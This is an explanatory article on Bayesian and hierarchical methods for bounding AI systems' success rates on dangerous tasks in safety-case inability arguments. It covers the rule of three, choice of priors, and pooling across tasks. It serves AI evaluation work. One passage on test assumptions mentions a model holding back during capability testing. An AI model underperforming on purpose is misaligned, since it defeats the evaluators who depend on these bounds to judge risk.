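# Bayesian and hierarchical pooling of evidence for upper bounds on AI capability

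## What a capability upper bound claims, and what pooling adds

A capability upper bound is a value that an AI system's success rate on a task lies below, with a stated probability or confidence. Evaluators compute such bounds when a system has failed every attempt at something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. A system that fails ten times in a row may still succeed one time in fifty, and the bound limits how high that rate could plausibly be. Attempts are expensive, so evaluators often have only a few per task, which makes the bounds loose. Pooling tightens them by adding evidence from other tasks, from earlier versions of the same model or related models, and from the general trend of AI capability. The methods are mostly Bayesian, which means that they start with a probability distribution for the unknown success rate and update it with the test results.

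### Inability arguments and proxy tasks

These bounds matter mainly as evidence in safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "safety case" to mean an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it could not do the harmful thing if it tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It defines inability as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards", which separates inability arguments from arguments that safeguards would stop the system, or that the system could do X but reliably would not.

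Their template starts from the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a person without technical skills uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity trainee would. Because nobody can run that experiment on a real power grid, the developer substitutes proxy tasks that are concrete, feasible to run, and correlated with the capability in question. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the system must find a string of text hidden in a target computer. The developer then compares the system's scores with thresholds that reflect how people at different skill levels perform. The proxies are adequate if the system's failure on them implies that the risk model is of no concern.

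Google DeepMind used an argument of this form for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company argued that a model would need both expert-level stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, and offered results on proxy tasks as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

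Statistics supports only one step in this chain of argument, the step from "the system failed the proxy tasks" to "the system cannot do the proxy tasks". Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true or false, and leave assigning probabilities to future work. An upper bound puts a number on that one claim. It does not show whether the proxies were well chosen, and reaching a conclusion about risk takes much more argument. In Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case, the developer must show that the yearly probability of an event with a thousand or more deaths is under one in ten million. A small set of failed attempts cannot come close to establishing a probability that low, so most of the support has to come from the argument about attackers, targets and proxies.

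### The bound for a single task

Let the success rate $p$ be the probability that one attempt by a given system, in a given test setup, completes a given task. If the evaluator makes $n$ independent attempts, the probability of exactly $y$ successes is

$$P(y \mid p) = \binom{n}{y} p^y (1-p)^{n-y}.$$

This is the binomial likelihood when viewed as a function of $p$ with the observed $y$ held fixed. If every attempt fails, it simplifies to $(1-p)^n$.

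The exact 95% bound comes from asking how large $p$ could be before an unbroken run of failures becomes a one-in-twenty event. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving gives

$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For ten failures this is $1 - 0.741$, or about 26%. Since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ when $p$ is small, the bound is roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. This approximation is rough at ten attempts (30% against the exact 26%) but very close at two hundred (1.50% against 1.49%). The exact expression also works at any confidence level, an advantage that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* stresses for small clinical trials. With 0.01 in place of 0.05, for example, ten failures give a 99% bound of 37%.

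The textbook error bar is useless when no attempt succeeds. It estimates the standard error as $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed share of successes and $n$ is the number of attempts, so with no successes the estimate is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the interval then has no width, which implies certainty however few attempts were made.

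*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the exact bound to red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. To get a bound below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 failures in a row. That is practical for short prompts but much less so for agentic tasks, in which a model works with tools over many steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports five runs per task in each test condition, with a cap of 100 million tokens (word fragments the model reads and writes) per run on the longest task. If all five runs fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 45%.

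All these calculations assume independent attempts in a fixed test setup. Independence can fail when many prompts come from one template. Kaur uses a standard correction under which ten prompts with a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes carry about as much information as five independent ones. The fixed setup matters more, because prompting, tools, token budget and scoring rule all affect $p$. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger budgets and repeated submissions raised scores on several benchmarks, so some failures at ordinary budgets were due to the test rather than the model. The model could therefore exceed the bound with better prompting or tools. The bound also does not cover a model that holds back during testing. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that capability tests presuppose a model performing "to the best of its abilities".

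### Confidence bounds and credible bounds

The 26% figure is a confidence bound, and the 95% describes the procedure that produced it. An evaluator who used that procedure repeatedly would state a bound below the true success rate at most one time in twenty, whatever the true rate was. The calculation does not show that there is a 95% probability that this system's success rate is below 26%. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use a deliberately contrived example to show how much the two readings can differ. Their procedure takes two measurements from a continuous population and reports an interval covering every number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. Half of all such intervals contain the true mean, which makes this a valid 50% confidence procedure, yet anyone who looks at a particular interval knows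 for certain whether the mean is in it.

A probability statement about the success rate itself needs a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believed about $p$ before the test. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior. The 95% credible bound is the value with 95% of the posterior below it. With a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, $n$ failures and no successes give a posterior density proportional to $(1-p)^n$. The posterior probability that $p$ exceeds $u$ is $(1-u)^{n+1}$, so the credible bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/(n+1)}$. For ten failures, the bound is 24%.

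The 24% and 26% bounds are close because the prior is uniform, and other reasonable priors move the credible bound a great deal. This dependence on the prior is a drawback of the Bayesian approach, but it also makes pooling possible, because evidence from other tasks and other models can enter the calculation through the prior.

### Twenty tasks, ten attempts each

Suppose an evaluator has a suite of 20 dangerous tasks, makes 10 attempts at each, and sees no successes. Analyzed separately, each task has an upper bound of 26% on its success rate. If the evaluator treats all 200 attempts as attempts at one task, the same results give a bound of 1.5%.

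Both figures are correct answers to different questions. Write $p_1, \dots, p_{20}$ for the tasks' success rates and $\bar p$ for their average. The probability of 200 failures is the product of the twenty terms $(1-p_i)^{10}$. For a given average, that product is largest when all the rates are equal, so it is at most $(1-\bar p)^{200}$. An average above 1.5% would therefore produce 200 failures less than 5% of the time, so 1.5% is a sound bound on the average over the suite, whether or not the tasks resemble one another.

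This bound can be badly wrong for any particular task. Suppose the system cannot do nineteen of the twenty dangerous tasks but completes the other 20% of the time. Its average success rate is then 1%, which is below the bound. Ten attempts at the task it can do all fail with probability $0.8^{10}$, about 11%. So roughly one such evaluation in nine would record no successes and report a bound of 1.5%, far below the system's 20% success rate on that task.

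The red-team figure has the same ambiguity. If each of the 520 prompts ran once, 0.57% is a bound on the average over those prompts. For any single prompt, the only evidence is one failure, which gives an exact bound of 95%.

### Four target quantities

The target quantity is the quantity being bounded. For a suite of tasks, it could be the success rate on one named task, the average over the suite, the success rate on a new task of the same kind, or the highest success rate on any task in the suite. Statisticians who combine medical studies make similar distinctions. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) distinguish the effect in each study, the mean effect, the effect in a new study, and whether there is an effect in any study. They warn against reporting only the mean, and give an example of two collections of studies with the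 same mean and standard error, although one contains eight consistent trials and the other eighty widely scattered results.

For the running example, the 200 failures support these 95% confidence bounds without any assumption that the tasks have similar success rates:

| Target quantity | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| One named task | 26% |
| Average over the 20 tasks | 1.5% |
| New task of the same kind (average over all such tasks) | 14%, if the 20 are a random sample of them |
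| Most achievable task of the 20 | 26% |

The 14% comes from the worst case for sampling, in which the system always completes some tasks and never completes the rest. If it could complete 14% of the tasks, a random sample of 20 would contain none of those with probability $0.86^{20}$, about 5%. Repeating attempts at the same 20 tasks would not reduce this probability, but sampling more tasks would.

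The confidence bound for the most achievable task is the same as for a named task because the other nineteen may all be impossible, in which case only its own ten failures count. The credible bound is higher, at 42% with an independent uniform prior on each task. Before any test, those twenty priors together imply an 88% probability that the system has a success rate above 90% on at least one task, and ten failures on each task only partly offset this. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this approach more generally in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. They compute a posterior for each prompt and use the same set of posteriors to derive the average, the worst case, or the number of prompts above a threshold.

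Mistaking one target for another also produces intervals of the wrong width in ordinary benchmarks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. Lumping one model's 495 runs together gave an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for those 99, because results varied far more between problems than between runs of the same problem. On average, models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

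An inability argument is seldom about the average success rate over the suite. If completing any one of the tasks would be enough to cause harm, the relevant quantity is the success rate on the task the model is most likely to complete. If the tasks stand in for targets that an attacker will choose later, the relevant quantity is the success rate on a new task.

None of the four is the share of tasks that the system could ever complete. Ye (2026) explains in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* that test results give no useful upper bound on that share, since a task with no recorded success may still have a small positive success rate. In the running example, a system with a 1% success rate on all 20 tasks would have a 13% chance of failing all 200 attempts. Given 100 more attempts at one of those tasks, it would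 have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Degrees of pooling

To get an upper bound below 26% for a named task, the evaluator has to assume that the other tasks are informative about it. A tutorial for Stan, a software package for Bayesian modelling, describes three options. Complete pooling gives every task the same success rate, while no pooling treats the rates as unrelated. Partial pooling lets the rates differ but assumes they come from a shared distribution, so results on each task inform the estimates for the rest.

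The tutorial's example is the batting record of 18 baseball players, each with 45 turns at bat. Complete pooling estimates a single success rate of 27%. With no pooling, the estimates run from 17% for the weakest hitter to 40% for the strongest, a wider spread than is plausible in baseball. Partial pooling pulls each player's estimate toward the group, an effect called shrinkage. The less the players' rates seem to vary, the stronger the pull. Complete pooling is equivalent to assuming that the rates don't vary at all, and no pooling to assuming that their variation is unlimited.

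Partial pooling requires the evaluator to judge the tasks exchangeable, which means that before seeing results, they know nothing that distinguishes the tasks in ways relevant to their success rates. Higgins and colleagues describe this as expecting the underlying effects to be similar but not identical. The tasks need not be a random sample, so this judgement can be reasonable even though evaluators deliberately write or select dangerous tasks.

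In the running example, complete pooling puts the bound for every task, tested or new, at 1.5%. With no pooling, the bound for each tested task stays at 26% (24% as a credible bound with a uniform prior). A new task then has a credible bound of 95%, which comes from the uniform prior alone because the other tasks are treated as unrelated. Partial pooling gives a bound in between, depending on how much the success rates vary from task to task. The baseball data contain direct evidence about variation, because the players' hits ranged from 7 to 18. Twenty zeros contain very little such evidence. They fit a suite in which every rate is negligible, and they fit almost as well a suite in which one rate is 5% and the other nineteen are zero, so the bound depends heavily on the evaluator's prior assumptions about the variation.

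## Choosing a prior for one task with no successes

The credible bound of 24% after ten failures depends on the uniform prior. Other priors that statisticians have proposed for people with no prior knowledge give bounds of 17%, 14% or a small fraction of 1% from the same ten failures. Hierarchical models are also sensitive to the choice of prior, and the effect is easiest to see with a single task.

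### How failures update a beta prior

The usual prior for a success rate is a beta distribution, written Beta($a,b$). Its density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$ and its mean is $a/(a+b)$. Setting $a=b=1$ gives the uniform prior. An evaluator who records $n$ failures and no successes multiplies the density by the likelihood $(1-p)^n$. The product is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b+n-1}$, which is another beta distribution, so the whole update is

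$$\text{Beta}(a,\,b) \;\rightarrow\; \text{Beta}(a,\,b+n).$$

Each failure adds one to $b$, and a success would add one to $a$. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, therefore treat a Beta($a,b$) prior as equivalent to having already seen $a$ successes in $a+b$ attempts. The sum $a+b$ is the prior strength.

When the plausible rates are small, the 95% credible bound is roughly $c_a/(b+n)$, where $c_a$ is the 95th percentile of a gamma distribution with shape $a$. For $a=1$ the constant is 3.00, which gives the rule of three again. For $a=0.5$ it is 1.92, and for $a=0.01$ it is about 0.003. Each failure adds to $b$, so its starting value eventually matters little, but $a$ stays the same until an attempt succeeds. Choosing $a=0.5$ instead of $a=1$ therefore lowers the bound by about a third, whether there have been a hundred failures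 or a million. This happens because a record with no successes contains no evidence that the rate is above zero, so all such evidence has to come from the prior (Kerman, 2011, *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*).

### Three priors meant to express ignorance

Three beta priors are commonly used when nothing is known about the success rate: the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1); the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5); and the Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0). According to *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013), the uniform prior is flat on the probability itself, the Jeffreys prior on an arcsine transformation of it, and the Haldane prior on the log-odds. Deciding to spread the probability evenly therefore does not settle which prior to use.

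The table gives 95% credible bounds under these priors, with Beta(0.01, 0.01) standing in for Haldane's. It also includes an informative prior, Beta(1, 49), which might suit an evaluator who expects a success rate of around 2%. The last column gives the probability that a system whose success rate equals the ten-failure bound would fail ten times in a row.

| Prior | Bound after 10 failures | Bound after 100 failures | Chance of 10 failures at the 10-failure bound |
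|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 23.8% | 2.9% | 7% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 17.1% | 1.9% | 15% |
| Near-Haldane, Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 0.035% | 0.0034% | 99.6% |
| Informative, Beta(1, 49) | 5.0% | 2.0% | 60% |

The last column separates the test's contribution from the prior's. Ten failures are evidence against a success rate of 24%, because a system that good would rarely fail ten times in a row, but they are almost no evidence against a rate of 0.035%. *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples* recommends looking at $(1-p)^n$ in its own right. Where it is close to 1, the experiment can barely distinguish between values of $p$, and a limit in that region reflects the prior.

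After 100 failures, the Jeffreys bound is slightly lower than the informative one, even though the Jeffreys prior is meant to express ignorance and is worth only one attempt, compared with fifty for the informative prior. The bound is lower because the Jeffreys prior has a smaller $a$.

The near-Haldane prior is an extreme case of the same thing. About 40% of its probability lies on success rates below one in ten billion, and another 40% lies equally close to 1. It therefore assumes that the system probably either almost never succeeds or almost always does. A single failure nearly rules out the second possibility and puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 0.6%. Kerman considers conclusions of this kind from one trial "excessively informative", although the literature often presents such priors as noninformative.

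Haldane's prior itself gives no bound. Its density is proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, and the area under that curve is infinite, which makes the prior improper. An improper prior can still be usable if the data make the area under the posterior finite, and here one success and one failure would be enough. After failures alone, the posterior is proportional to

$$\frac{(1-p)^{n-1}}{p},$$

which behaves like $1/p$ near zero. The area under $1/p$ between $\varepsilon$ and any fixed rate grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With no finite total there is nothing to rescale to one, and so no 95th percentile. *Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes* describes the same breakdown for counts of rare events. A prior of this kind gives equal weight to every order of magnitude, infinitely many orders of magnitude lie below any given rate, and a count of zero cannot tell them apart.

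Cutting the prior off at some minimum success rate restores a proper posterior, but the bound then depends heavily on that floor. With a prior proportional to $1/p$ and a floor of one in a thousand, ten failures give a bound of 9.6%. The bound falls to 4.8% with a floor of one in a million, and to 2.9% with one in a billion. No test of ten attempts could help the evaluator choose between these floors.

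### The case for the uniform prior

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen have argued over several papers that the uniform prior is the right default when there are no successes. In *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008), they object mainly to beta priors with a parameter below 1, which include the Jeffreys prior. According to Kerman, their examples show that such priors influence the posterior too much, sometimes even when the number of observations exceeds the prior strength. The Jeffreys density is infinite at $p=0$ and stays infinite there after any number of failures, so the prior reinforces the conclusion the failures already favor. Under the uniform prior, the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood.

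*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) gives a further argument for the uniform prior. Among the common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one due to the statistician Arnold Zellner agree with the rule of three, which comes from the exact confidence bound. The paper also corrects a misuse of the rule. The rule limits the underlying success rate, and the number of successes varies around that rate, but people sometimes conclude that after 100 failures, three is a reasonable upper limit for the number of successes in the next 100 attempts. With a uniform prior and 100 failures, the probability of more than three successes in the next 100 attempts is 5.9%, and of more than four it is 2.9%. The 95% limit is therefore four, and Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for predicted counts. *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*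 (Tuyl, 2017) extends the defense of the uniform prior to outcomes with more than two categories, where a proposed alternative is again inadequate when some counts are zero.

How often a bound falls below the true success rate also matters for a safety claim. A system with an 18% success rate fails ten times in a row 14% of the time, and an evaluator using the Jeffreys prior would then report a bound of 17%. With the uniform prior, the chance of seeing ten failures and reporting a bound below the true rate is at most 7%, whatever that rate is.

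Winkler and colleagues also criticize symmetric priors, including the uniform, for putting half their probability on rates above 50%, which hardly anyone would believe about a rare event. Kerman finds that the uniform prior pulls estimates toward 50%, with a posterior median of about $0.7/n$ after $n$ failures. He proposes Beta(1/3, 1/3) instead, which gives a median near $0.1/n$ and an upper bound of 14% after ten failures. Atwood and Vaurio (2014) report in *Zero failure data* that reliability engineers, who work with very dependable components, consider even the Jeffreys prior pessimistic.

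These criticisms show that the uniform prior is often unrealistic, but most of the errors they describe make the bound too high. In an inability argument, too high a bound leads to more testing, which is better than risking the use of a dangerous system because the bound was too low. This is a good reason to choose the uniform prior when an evaluator needs a default, but not to use a default when real information is available.

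### An informative prior at work

The standard example of such information comes from radiology. Suppose a contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer, is known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of $3/167$, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the risk of the old agent.

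Winkler and colleagues argue that this ignores most of what a radiologist knows. They set the prior mean at the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and suppose a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%, five times the old agent's. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution, with a prior strength of 28 patients, fits both assumptions. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior is Beta(0.042, 194.96), with a mean of 0.022% and a 95% bound of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. They also tried prior strengths from 1 to 5,000 patients with the same mean, and the bound never went above 0.4%.

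The example supports their general point, but it also shows that a reasonable-sounding prior can easily imply more than its author intended. The 0.11% bound is below the old agent's risk, so the radiologist would now be at least 95% sure that the new agent is safer. Yet if the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. Most of the radiologist's confidence comes from the prior. Because $a$ is only 0.042, the prior already gives an 89% probability that the new agent is safer, and it puts half of its probability on risks below about one and a half in a billion. The two stated judgements don't require anyone to put that much probability on such small risks.

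Browne and Eddings each objected to the article in *Letters to the Editor* (2002), on behalf of investigators who would not want these priors. Browne argued that an investigator unwilling to adopt a prior still needs a confidence bound, and that $3/n$ approximates it poorly in small samples, overstating it by 20% or more with fewer than nine observations. He proposed $3/(n+1.7)$, which stays within about 1% of the exact bound for three or more observations. For ten failures it gives 25.6%, while the exact bound is 25.9%. He also misstated the exact formula as $1-0.95^{1/n}$, which would give 0.5% for ten failures.

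In their reply, the authors corrected the formula and cited the mistake as evidence for his remark that few people know it. They argued that prior information becomes more important as samples shrink, since there are fewer data points to "speak for themselves", and that investigators with small samples are obliged to think hard about it. They would rather teach people to reason about priors than improve a rule for avoiding them.

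Eddings objected to using any probability distribution to represent ignorance and suggested reporting every success rate whose likelihood is at least $1/k$ of the maximum. With $k=20$, this reproduces the exact 95% confidence bound. The common choices $k=8$ and $k=32$ give upper bounds of 19% and 29% after ten failures. Winkler agreed that investigators should report the likelihood, but said that people usually have to make a decision, which requires a posterior. He wanted experimenters to commit to a prior, report the result, and show how other reasonable priors would change it.

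For dangerous-capability tests, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a confidence bound and a posterior are answers to different questions. The problem is reporting a posterior bound as though it came from the failures alone, when it also depends on the prior.

### Putting half the probability on "cannot do it at all"

Evaluators who suspect that a system cannot do a task may want a prior that gives positive probability to a success rate of exactly zero, which no beta prior does. The simplest such prior gives probability one half to $p=0$ and spreads the other half uniformly from 0 to 1.

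If $p=0$, then $n$ failures are certain. If $p$ is uniform, their average probability is $1/(n+1)$. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability that the system cannot do the task is

$$\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{n+1}} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After ten failures, the probability that $p$ is zero is 11/12, or 92%. The remaining probability, $1/(n+2)$, is distributed like the posterior from the uniform prior alone, so the probability that $p$ exceeds $u$ is $(1-u)^{n+1}/(n+2)$. Setting this to 0.05 with $n=10$ gives $(1-u)^{11}=0.6$, and the bound is 4.5%, compared with 23.8% under the uniform prior alone. After 18 failures, only 1/20 of the probability is left on rates above zero, and the 95% bound is exactly zero.

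A bound of zero does not prove that the system can't do the task, because the evaluator still gives a 5% probability that it can. If it can, its success rate is probably several percent. Overall, the posterior gives a 4% chance that 100 more attempts would include a success. The gap between the bound and the probability that the system can do some task is larger for a suite. With ten failures on each of 20 tasks and an independent prior of this kind for each, every task has a bound of 4.5%, but the probability that the system can do at least one of them is 82%.

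The bound also depends heavily on the size of the lump. Putting 10% of the probability at zero instead of 50% gives a bound of 18% after ten failures. With 90% at zero, the bound is zero after two failures.

Such priors have a respectable motive. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (Singpurwalla and Lai, 2020) considers the opposite case, a product that has passed all $n$ of its tests. With a uniform prior, the probability that it will pass every test in a future series tends to zero as the series grows, however many tests it has already passed. Experimenters find this absurd. Jeffreys responded by putting extra probability on "always passes" and "never passes", and José Bernardo later proposed a lump of probability on "always passes" that leads to the same $(n+1)/(n+2)$. In AI evaluation, a lump at zero allows repeated failure to confirm that the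 system will never succeed, but that effect is not a reason to believe in the lump.

### What could justify the lump

Haldane himself had a good reason for using a lump of prior probability. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) describes an example he published in 1932 about a species of primrose with twelve pairs of chromosomes. Two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes in 11/12 of cases, and new combinations of their traits then appear at a rate of exactly 50%. In the other 1/12, the rate is somewhere between 0 and 50%. Haldane could put a lump of 11/12 at 50% because he knew the mechanism and could count the chromosomes. The lump could also be overturned by data. In a family of 400 seedlings with 160 new combinations, its probability fell from 92% to 3%.

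If a prior gives some probability to a success rate of exactly zero, each failure raises that probability. A run of failures therefore can't correct a prior that gave zero too much weight, and only a success can rule zero out. The initial weight has to be based on evidence other than those failures.

Evaluators sometimes know of a mechanism that makes an AI system's success rate exactly zero. For example, they may inspect the network and find that the test environment has no route to the target machine. But a lump of prior probability at zero would then apply only to that setup, and an inability argument must also cover setups in which an attacker supplies what was missing. That may be just a larger token budget, which raised scores in McFadyen and colleagues' tests.

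It is hard to defend a success probability of exactly zero for the model itself. Language models normally choose each token at random from a distribution that gives every token some probability, so if any sequence of outputs would complete the task, the model has some chance of producing it, though some settings discard the least likely tokens. The lump at zero is better read as "too rare to matter", perhaps below one in a million. This changes the arithmetic very little, because ten failures are almost equally likely under either reading, but the evaluator now has to show that success is too rare to matter rather than impossible.

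Track records are a more promising source. An evaluator could take earlier tasks on which similar systems failed ten times, run each one several hundred more times, and count how many ever produced a success. If half of them never did, that would support a prior with a large lump near zero for similar tasks. Singpurwalla and Lai reserve a prior with lumps at both ends for items that have already been vetted, such as software whose developers have found and removed most of the faults. The analogy is reasonable as long as the vetting is real. Zhou and colleagues observed that models tend to pass all runs of a programming problem or fail all of them, which also suggests that many success rates are near zero or one. But five runs cannot show that a rate is below one in ten, let alone one in a million.

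Without evidence of this sort, the move from 23.8% to 4.5% is just the evaluator's initial opinion that the task is probably impossible.

### Eliciting a prior

If an evaluator has relevant knowledge, a beta prior can usually express it. Winkler and colleagues found it relatively easy to elicit the prior mean and one or two percentiles. The following procedure builds on theirs.

The evaluator first chooses the prior's mean, which is the probability that a single attempt at the task will succeed. This estimate might come from similar tasks or a capability trend, and the evaluator should write it down, with the reasons, before running the test. The evaluator then chooses the 95th percentile, the success rate that the evaluator thinks the system has only a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding. Suppose the mean is 2% and the 95th percentile is 6%.

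A mean of 2% requires $b=49a$. The evaluator tries values of $a$ in a spreadsheet until the 95th percentile is close to the intended value. With $a=1$, that percentile is 5.9%, so Beta(1, 49) is a good fit.

A mean and a 95th percentile do not always determine a single beta, so the search should continue after the first match. Kerman found that both Beta(0.042, 29.38) and Beta(0.224, 156.4) fitted when imitating the contrast-agent prior with slightly different inputs. For the original inputs, the second solution is about Beta(0.224, 149), and after 167 patients it gives a bound of 0.35%, three times the published 0.11%. In the present example, the second solution is roughly Beta(0.016, 0.78). It matches the stated mean of 2% and 95th percentile of 6%, but after ten failures its bound is about 0.2%, compared with 5.0% for Beta(1, 49).

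Hypothetical results can help an evaluator choose between the candidate priors, and Kerman recommends examining them before any data come in. One success in ten attempts would give a posterior mean of 3.3% with Beta(1, 49) and 9.4% with the rival prior. An evaluator who would abandon the 2% estimate after a single success does not hold a prior as strong as Beta(1, 49). The rival prior is suitable only if the evaluator would lower the bound from 6% to 0.2% after ten failures. If neither prior gives acceptable results, the evaluator should revise the percentile or add another one, such as the median.

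Some experts find it hard to give even two numbers. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) reduces the task to asking whether certain "borderline" priors are plausible. Similarly, if a decision depends on lowering the bound to 5% after ten failures, the evaluator can calculate that a Beta(1, $b$) prior needs $b$ of about 49 and ask the expert whether that much prior evidence is credible.

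The last step is to convert the prior into an equivalent number of failures. With $a=1$, the bound after $n$ real failures is $1-0.05^{1/(b+n)}$, which equals the confidence bound for $b+n$ failures. A Beta(1, 49) prior is therefore equivalent to 49 failures. The evaluator who reports 5.0% after ten attempts is reporting the confidence bound for 59 failures in a row, and needs to justify the 49 that were not observed.

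## Fitting one distribution of success rates across tasks

An evaluator can use results from other tasks to justify the 49 unobserved failures behind a Beta(1, 49) prior. If the system has also failed at nineteen similar tasks, those attempts are evidence about the success rates typical of such tasks. A hierarchical model treats the tasks' success rates as draws from one shared distribution, estimates that distribution from all the results together, and uses it as the prior for each task, so the evaluator doesn't have to pick $a$ and $b$ by hand. This works well when the suite contains some successes, but if it contains none, the results leave the shared distribution almost undetermined, and the evaluator's assumptions about that distribution determine the bound.

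### The beta-binomial model

Suppose the system makes $n_j$ attempts at task $j$ and succeeds $y_j$ times. The model has two layers:

$$p_j \sim \text{Beta}(a,b), \qquad y_j \mid p_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j,\,p_j).$$

In the first layer, tasks are exchangeable because their success rates all come from the same distribution. Evaluators who know that some tasks are harder than others can replace this layer with a regression on difficulty.

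Nobody observes the rates $p_j$ themselves, so learning about $a$ and $b$ means averaging over the values that $p_j$ could take. Multiplying the binomial probability by the beta density and integrating gives

$$P(y_j \mid a,b) = \binom{n_j}{y_j}\frac{B(a+y_j,\; b+n_j-y_j)}{B(a,b)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, the constant that gives a beta density an area of one. This is the beta-binomial distribution. Multiplying it across all the tasks gives the marginal likelihood, which measures how well each pair $(a,b)$ accounts for the whole set of results.

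For any given $a$ and $b$, each task's posterior follows from the update for a single task. It is Beta($a+y_j,\; b+n_j-y_j$), with mean

$$\frac{a+y_j}{a+b+n_j}.$$

This estimate is a weighted average of the task's observed rate and the group mean $a/(a+b)$, with weight $(a+b)/(a+b+n_j)$ on the group mean. The sum $a+b$ is the strength of the prior fitted to the suite, and a larger sum shrinks each task's estimate further toward the group mean.

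Statisticians handle the unknown $a$ and $b$ in two ways. Empirical Bayes estimates the single best-fitting pair, usually by maximizing the marginal likelihood, then treats it as known. A full hierarchical model puts a hyperprior on $a$ and $b$, multiplies it by the marginal likelihood, and averages the task posteriors over the pairs that remain plausible. Because there are only two parameters, a computer can do this on a grid. Stern (2019), in *Bayesian Statistical Analysis (Part 2)*, warns that empirical Bayes understates uncertainty about individual rates because it ignores the possibility that the fitted pair is wrong.

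### Rat tumors, and a zero that pooling raises

The standard teaching example, from the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* by Andrew Gelman and colleagues, uses 71 groups of laboratory rats that served as untreated controls in separate experiments. Overall, 267 of the 1,739 rats (15%) developed a certain tumor, but none did in fourteen of the groups, which had 17 to 20 rats each.

Dave (2025), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, fits the first 70 groups with a simple form of empirical Bayes. The observed tumor rates have a mean of 13.6% and a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and a Beta(1.38, 8.75) distribution has the same mean and standard deviation. For a group with no tumors in 20 rats, the posterior is Beta(1.38, 28.75), with a mean of 4.6%, so pooling raises the estimate above the observed rate of zero. Pooling lowers the estimate for the last group, which had 4 tumors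 in 14 rats, from 29% to 22%.

Pooling barely lowers the upper bound for the group with no tumors. The 95% credible bound is 12% with pooling, compared with 13% under a uniform prior. Tumor rates of 10% or 20% are common in the other groups, so their data give no reason to expect a rate near zero in this one. Similarly, in a dangerous-capability suite, a few successes on other tasks can raise the estimate for a task the system has never completed.

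The choice of hyperprior matters even with 71 groups. The textbook uses one that is flat on the mean $a/(a+b)$ and on $(a+b)^{-1/2}$, which is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the rates. Pananos, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Binomial Model*, find that the resulting posterior peaks at $a=2.21$ and $b=13.27$, values that give the zero group a mean of 6.2%. Li (2020), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Model*, also tries independent exponential distributions for $a$ and $b$, each with a mean of 1,000. The posterior averages of $a$ and $b$ are then 3.4 and 20.5, which put the zero group's mean near 8%.

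A notebook from the University of Illinois' *NRT Lectures* computes the zero group's mean directly under both hyperpriors and gets 5.4% and 8.0%, but the simulations were very short and the software flagged them as unreliable. Dave's figure is lower than all of these partly because it comes from matching the spread of the observed rates, which includes random variation from small samples. This overstates how much the true rates vary, so the zeros are pulled too little toward the overall mean.

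### Empirical Bayes when every task shows zero

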